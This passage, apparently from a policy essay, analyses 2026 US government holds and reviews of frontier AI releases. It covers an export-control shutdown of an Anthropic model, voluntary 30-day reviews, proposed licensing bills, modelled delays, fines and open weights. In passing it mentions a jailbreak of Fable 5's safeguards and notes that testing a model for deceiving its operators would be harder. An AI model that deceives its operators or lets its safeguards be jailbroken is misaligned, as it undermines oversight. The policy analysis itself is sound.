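Both cases were also mostly about hacking. The order's classified test covers only cyber capabilities, and the government was worried about a Fable 5 jailbreak that Amazon could demonstrate and Anthropic could block. Testing whether a model deceives its operators might take much longer, because testers would have no such demonstration to start from and no agreed way to show that the problem was gone.

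Officials also had complete discretion over the timing, since no law set a deadline and in June they had no finished framework to follow. They had reasons to hurry because the companies were losing sales and the administration wanted to stay ahead of China. Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass told Semafor that the government had acted "in just two weeks". An agency with a statutory process and less political attention might take longer, though it might also avoid some of the confusion that caused delays in June.

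Companies' own caution has sometimes held models back for longer than the government has. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 but withheld models that capable from general release until it had better safeguards. It released the first one, Fable 5, 63 days later, a wait more than three times as long as the government's shutdown of Fable 5. Anthropic says it made Fable 5's filters deliberately broad so that it could launch sooner, which suggests that the wait would otherwise have been longer.

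### Voluntary review or licensing system?

The administration says its reviews are voluntary. After Axios reported the green light for GPT-5.6, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official pointed to the June 2 order, which Axios paraphrased as barring any mandatory licensing. But Section 3(c) of the order provides only that nothing "in this section" authorizes a licensing requirement. It leaves other laws untouched, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

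For two weeks, Anthropic could not legally provide Mythos 5 to foreigners without a license. Lutnick used that word himself in his letter to the company, which stated when "a license will no longer be required". The license was for exports, but it had the effect of a license to operate because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans.

GPT-5.6 is a harder case. OpenAI agreed to a request, and no one has identified a law it would have broken by refusing. But it agreed two weeks after the government had forced its main rival's best model offline. In an article for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Adam Conner describes the use of export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. Conner also wrote the Lawfare article, so the two are not independent support for the same view.

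Other critics have separately concluded that the system amounts to licensing. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who calls it "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI before becoming a critic, calls it an informal licensing regime with no consistent rules. Most of these critics do not object to government review itself. Transformer argues that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but that Washington has built the worst version of it, which is arbitrary and acts after release. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair law, but that the June 12 order did not meet that standard. It warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry.

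Politics may partly explain what happened to Anthropic. The company was already disputing military uses of its models with the Pentagon, and the government had labeled it a supply chain risk. Transformer says it is hard to tell whether officials acted out of concern for safety or dislike of the company. If they acted out of dislike, the 19 days are weak evidence of how long a review takes. But politics is probably not the whole explanation, because OpenAI was on better terms with the administration and its model still reached the public 13 days late.

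"Licensing" describes the events of June and July well, but the public can't tell whether it describes the system since August, because that depends on a document they cannot read. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticizes the administration's repeated reversals, and the Brennan Center suggested soon after the June 12 order that the episode might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI. A company in Anthropic's position could sue, but a court probably would not have ruled before Fable 5 was back online. In practice, officials can therefore keep a hold in place for two or three weeks whether or not it is lawful.

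## Would either plan have delayed release?

If developers could comply with the 2025 bill just by cooperating, a well-prepared developer would face no delay. If they had to wait for a test report, the delay would depend mostly on how early they submitted the model, and a 90-day review could last longer than the gap between two major models. Under the 2023 framework, a company license would rarely have delayed a release after the first one, but requiring approval for each model could have delayed every release. The 2025 bill's minimum fine is too small to deter the leading developers by itself, and its ban would barely affect Chinese models.

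### GPT-6.2 Astra under the 2025 bill

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. Applying the bill to this release means assuming that the testing program was running, that OpenAI trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, and that it would have chosen the same date without any review. OpenAI has not confirmed the second, and the third may be wrong if the company already plans around the government's voluntary reviews.

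The table uses three review lengths from real proposals. President Trump's June order allows up to 30 days, Senator Warner's bill has 45, and the draft order that Trump dropped had 90. The table also uses three dates for OpenAI to hand over the model: the planned release date, November 2, and October 18. The added delay is the review length minus the number of days between the handover and the planned release, or zero if the review is shorter than that gap.

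| Condition for release | Handover on the planned date | 15 days before | 30 days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation alone | 0 days | 0 days | 0 days |
| Report after 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | 0 days |
| Report after 45 days | 45 days | 30 days | 15 days |
| Report after 90 days | 90 days | 75 days | 60 days |
| Report with no deadline | No limit | No limit | No limit |

The first row assumes that OpenAI has already supplied everything the Department of Energy requested. MIRI describes the bill as requiring disclosure before deployment, so it would expect the row's result. The bill's wording also favors that result, though a cautious company might wait for the report anyway.

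Thirty days' notice seems achievable. Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview 42 days before the company announced it. If Anthropic had given testers that version at the same time, a 30-day review would have caused no delay, a 45-day review would have delayed release by three days, and a 90-day review by 48 days. These figures hold only if the testers accept an early version.

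Outside testing before launch could lengthen the delay. Several people outside OpenAI tried GPT-6.2 Astra early, including the developer Theo Browne, who sent the company a long letter about the model's faults. Under the bill's broad definition of "deploy", OpenAI would have had to comply before giving them access. If it wanted two weeks of outside testing between the report and the launch, a 30-day review with 30 days' notice would delay the launch by 14 days instead of zero.

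OpenAI had released the previous Astra model, GPT-6 Astra, 75 days earlier. A 30-day delay is 40 percent of that interval. With a 90-day review and no notice, GPT-6.2 Astra would have come out on February 15, 2027. At the same pace, its successor would have been ready on January 31, so OpenAI might have skipped GPT-6.2 Astra.

The interval is much shorter if every flagship model counts. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) found that Anthropic released a flagship every 46 days on average in the first half of 2026 and every 26 days in the second half, up to September 22. 财闻's *中美AI模型开发周期缩短至1/3，平均44天* (2026) cites a Nikkei count in which the average interval for American and Chinese developers has been 44 days since April, a third of the earlier figure.

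A review could delay each model without making releases less frequent. If each model came out 30 days later and the reviews could overlap, customers would still get a new Astra model every 75 days. The delays would add up only if one review had to finish before the next could start.

Even a constant delay could cost sales, because customers move on quickly. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, reports data from Vercel, a company that hosts software for developers, showing that AI models have a half-life of about six weeks. If demand for a finished model halved every 42 days whether or not it was on sale, a 30-day hold would lose this share of its total use:

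1 − 2^(−30/42) ≈ 39 percent

The figure for a 90-day hold is 77 percent. The company would lose less than this, since many customers would keep paying for its older models during the hold, and some of the decline comes from customers switching to its next model.

### A hold without a deadline

An open-ended hold on a model has the same effect as a refusal once the model is obsolete. GPT-6.2 Astra might become obsolete in two or three months. Federal courts can order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably, but judges rarely consider a delay of a few months unreasonable.

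The voluntary reviews of 2026 show how this could happen. On June 26, Dean Ball wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for getting a model licensed. A developer that doesn't know the requirements cannot tell which change to its model would end the hold. The 2025 bill has the same weakness if release depends on the report.

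The bill would remove one source of uncertainty. Under the June order, a classified test determines which models the government's framework covers. Reddy points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that a developer can therefore find out whether its model is covered only by taking part. The bill's threshold is public, so a company can check its own training records against it.

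Officials ended both 2026 holds within three weeks. That suggests they would not keep a famous company's best model off the market for long, but a small developer would have less influence over officials.

### A license for the company or approval for each model

A company license would have worked much like the table's first row. The text from Senator Blumenthal's office makes developers responsible for testing before deployment, which OpenAI and Anthropic already do. A company that already spent 30 days on the required tests would face no added delay if the rules required 30 days, and at most 15 days if they required 45. It could avoid even that delay by starting earlier. It would also have to register information about each new model, but could do so during testing.

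The exception is the first license, which could have held up a release unless Congress let applicants continue.

If Congress had instead required approval of each model, the lower rows would apply. With the 60-day limit from the 1938 drug law, a developer giving 30 days' notice would release 30 days late. With the 180-day limit from 1962, the delay would be 150 days, twice the interval between OpenAI's last two Astra models.

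Approval under the framework would also have affected more models than the bill's program. The framework could cover any model as capable as GPT-4, which by 2026 would include many cheap models for everyday work. The Center for AI Policy's suggested fast track for clearly harmless models would have helped some of these, but not a new frontier model.

### Queues

Anthropic and OpenAI together released 14 flagship models in the first 265 days of 2026, by 新智元's count, or about one every 19 days. The average number under review at once is the rate of arrival multiplied by the length of a review:

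(14 ÷ 265) × 30 ≈ 1.6 models

The figure for 90-day reviews is 4.8. If the Department had a single team that took 30 days per model, each new model would wait 11 days longer than the one before, and the fourteenth would wait 143 days before testing began. Giving 30 days' notice would not be enough for a developer to plan around that wait. Two teams could keep up if the models arrived at regular intervals.

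Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models between September 1 and 3, 2026, according to a CNBC report summarized in IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026). Sam Altman told CNBC that the releases clustered partly because everyone had come back from summer vacation. Nolan reported in *What AI slowdown?* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other on September 22.

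If four developers had each submitted a model 30 days before the September launches, two teams could have finished two on time, and the other two would have been 30 days late. Some of those models may have been too small for the bill to cover, so the queue could have been shorter. But developers would have had a reason to submit unfinished models early to get ahead of their rivals, which would have lengthened the queue.

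### Testing updated versions

Developers now update their models so often that it matters a lot whether each version needs its own review. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on September 22 and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, according to Last Week in AI (2026). The 2025 bill, as published by the U.S. Congress, defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool", so GPT-6.1 Sol would probably count as a new system. If OpenAI had submitted GPT-6.1 Sol for a 30-day review on September 22, its release would have been delayed by 23 days.

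Small updates are hard to exempt altogether. DeepSeek's July update to V4-Flash kept the model's structure and size and repeated only the later stage of training, according to IT之家's *70天超10款模型* (2026). Testers could not assume such a change was harmless, because later training can add abilities or weaken a model's refusals.

Reviewing every change could delay safety fixes. Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5 in June after the government objected to a weakness in the old one. If a new filter required a new 30-day review, customers would have to keep using the model with the weaker filter or go without it for another month. A sensible rule would let safety fixes take effect immediately and limit retesting after other updates to what had changed, but neither proposal contains one.

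Changes during a review cause a similar problem. Suppose OpenAI had submitted GPT-6.2 Astra on October 18 for a 30-day review and changed it 20 days later. If testers had started over, they would have finished on December 7, delaying release by 20 days. The table shows no delay for a 30-day review with 30 days' notice.

Developers can save the most time by running their own tests during the government's review. A 30-day review adds no delay if the company spends the same 30 days on its own tests. If the Department accepted only models that had already passed the company's tests, the review would add the full 30 days. The bill allows either arrangement. It also calls for independent outside assessments where feasible, which would lengthen the wait if they began only after the Department finished.

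### Would the fine deter a leading developer?

The bill's minimum fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), so the fine would be about 0.7 percent of it. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion on October 31, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026), so the fine would be less than 0.5 percent. Annualized figures project a short period over a whole year, so they can mislead when sales change quickly, but Anthropic's actual third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day.

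A company deciding whether to break the law would compare the fine with what it could earn by releasing early. Releasing 30 days early would incur a fine of at least $30 million. OpenAI takes in about $4.1 billion in 30 days, so a 0.7 percent increase in revenue from a new model would cover the minimum fine, ignoring the cost of serving the model. A popular model could raise revenue by far more than that, but an unpopular one might not raise it enough. OpenAI's revenue was roughly flat in the two months to the end of November, partly because GPT-6.2 was poorly received.

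The minimum penalty would seriously threaten a smaller company. A developer with $200 million in annual revenue would owe more than that for a year of violations.

The bill sets no maximum fine, however, so even a large company could not safely assume that it would pay only the minimum for a release. A fine of $50 million a day would come to more than $18 billion a year, over a third of OpenAI's annualized revenue. The Constitution forbids excessive fines, and the bill gives no guidance on when to go above the minimum, so a fine that large would face a legal challenge.

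The leading developers have other reasons to obey. Anthropic shut off two models worldwide when the Commerce Department ordered it to restrict them, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 when officials merely asked. Both companies sell to organizations that would hesitate to buy an illegally released product, and Anthropic now has public shareholders. A fine scaled to revenue would still deter better than a fixed minimum, because it would not become trivial as the companies grew.

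### Open weights cannot be recalled

If testers find a danger after release, a developer can withdraw a model it hosts but not one whose weights it has published. Khawam (2026) makes this point in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* and argues that export controls can still reduce the risks if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. The June order against Anthropic took Fable 5 offline because the model ran on servers where Anthropic could disable it. If people had downloaded the weights, they could have kept using the model.

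A 30-day review before an open release can prevent harm that no later order could undo, while for a hosted model it mainly prevents harm in the days before a withdrawal. The 2025 bill treats the two kinds of release alike, so a developer that complied could launch a hosted model and publish its weights the same day. Congress could instead let the hosted version come out first and require a longer wait for the weights, which would give outsiders time to find problems while the developer could still fix them.

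The fine is also poorly suited to open releases. It applies "per day of the violation", but publishing weights takes only a moment. If a court counted only the day of publication, the minimum fine would be $1 million for a release that can't be undone. If it counted every day the files stayed online, the developer could stop further fines by deleting its own copy, even though other people would still have theirs.

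The ban would affect American companies as well as Chinese ones. Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in early December 2026, according to Forlini. If Amazon used more than 10^26 operations to train it, the ban would have applied to the release.

The 2023 framework might have been stricter because of its limits on transferring advanced models to China and other adversaries. Anyone in those countries can download a model whose weights are public, so a law that applied the limits to public weights would have effectively banned open releases of advanced models. Blumenthal and Hawley did not say whether they intended this.

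### How the ban would reach foreign developers

Even if the 2025 bill's ban covered a Chinese developer, the Department would struggle to collect a fine unless the company had staff or assets within reach of American courts. The bill gives the Department no power to block a website or remove an app. The developer could release its model in China at any time, and if it published the weights there, Americans could probably download them the same day.

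Many Chinese models would be exempt anyway. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only about 48 billion of them at a time. By the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token, the training data needed to reach the threshold would be:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 48 × 10^9) ≈ 3.5 × 10^14 tokens

That is about 350 trillion tokens, or more than 20 times what DeepSeek used for V3, so LongCat-2.0 is very likely below the threshold.

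The ban also wouldn't cover American companies that only host Chinese models, and this market is large. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume OpenAI's hosted service for developers handled at the end of March. If the Department made developers wait for reports, Fireworks could offer a new Chinese model immediately while OpenAI waited to release its own.

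Congress could close part of this gap by extending the ban to companies that host covered models commercially. Individuals could still download the weights, but most businesses would need somebody to run such a large model for them.

### Would a review hand ground to China?

Reason argues that the bill would take time and resources away from "maintaining American AI dominance" and set the country back in the global race. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) similarly warned that the government's limits on releases in June could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals develop and sell competing models abroad.

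The best evidence for this view is that buyers now have good alternatives. Cloutier and colleagues think that the Chinese open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich. DeepSeek's August model scored 53 for agent work on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, against 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 63 for Claude Opus 5, according to IT之家. It cost an average of $0.06 per task, compared with $2.34 for Opus 5. A foreign business that could not get the newest American model might choose DeepSeek and never switch back.

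The argument is weaker for development. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers) could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. A 30-day hold is about a ninth of that time, and a 90-day hold is about a third. Even those fractions overstate the loss, because an American developer could still use its model to build the next one during a hold on release. Chinese developers would also have to wait longer to distill the American model.

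Taking Fable 5 offline for 19 days did not visibly hurt Anthropic's sales. The company's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May, before the shutdown, to $65 billion by the end of July, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*. Revenue might have grown faster without the shutdown, and Anthropic had other models to sell. Still, this case gives little reason to think that a leading company would lose its market over a delay of two or three weeks.

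Some politicians and AI executives support reviews. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Republican and a Democrat in Congress described the 30-day voluntary review as an important step. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body to test frontier models across the industry, and that other AI leaders have endorsed the idea. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the June order created the basis for a workable system but should have made it mandatory.

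A review might also prevent an abrupt withdrawal like Fable 5's, but that benefit must be weighed against the delay it adds. If a review delays every release by 15 days and a withdrawal takes a model offline for 19, the review saves time overall only if it cuts the chance of a withdrawal by at least 79 percentage points (15 ÷ 19). If a day offline does twice as much harm as a day's wait, because customers have already built products on the model, the threshold falls to 39 points. A review that finishes before the planned release date adds no delay, so it would be worth having even if it rarely prevented a withdrawal.

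Fable 5 is weak evidence that a review would work. Government testers examined its safeguards before launch, but the Commerce Department still intervened three days after release. The same could happen under the 2025 bill to a developer that had waited for its report, because the bill would not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls afterward. Congress could make the wait worthwhile for developers by protecting a reviewed model from withdrawal unless officials had new evidence of a serious danger.
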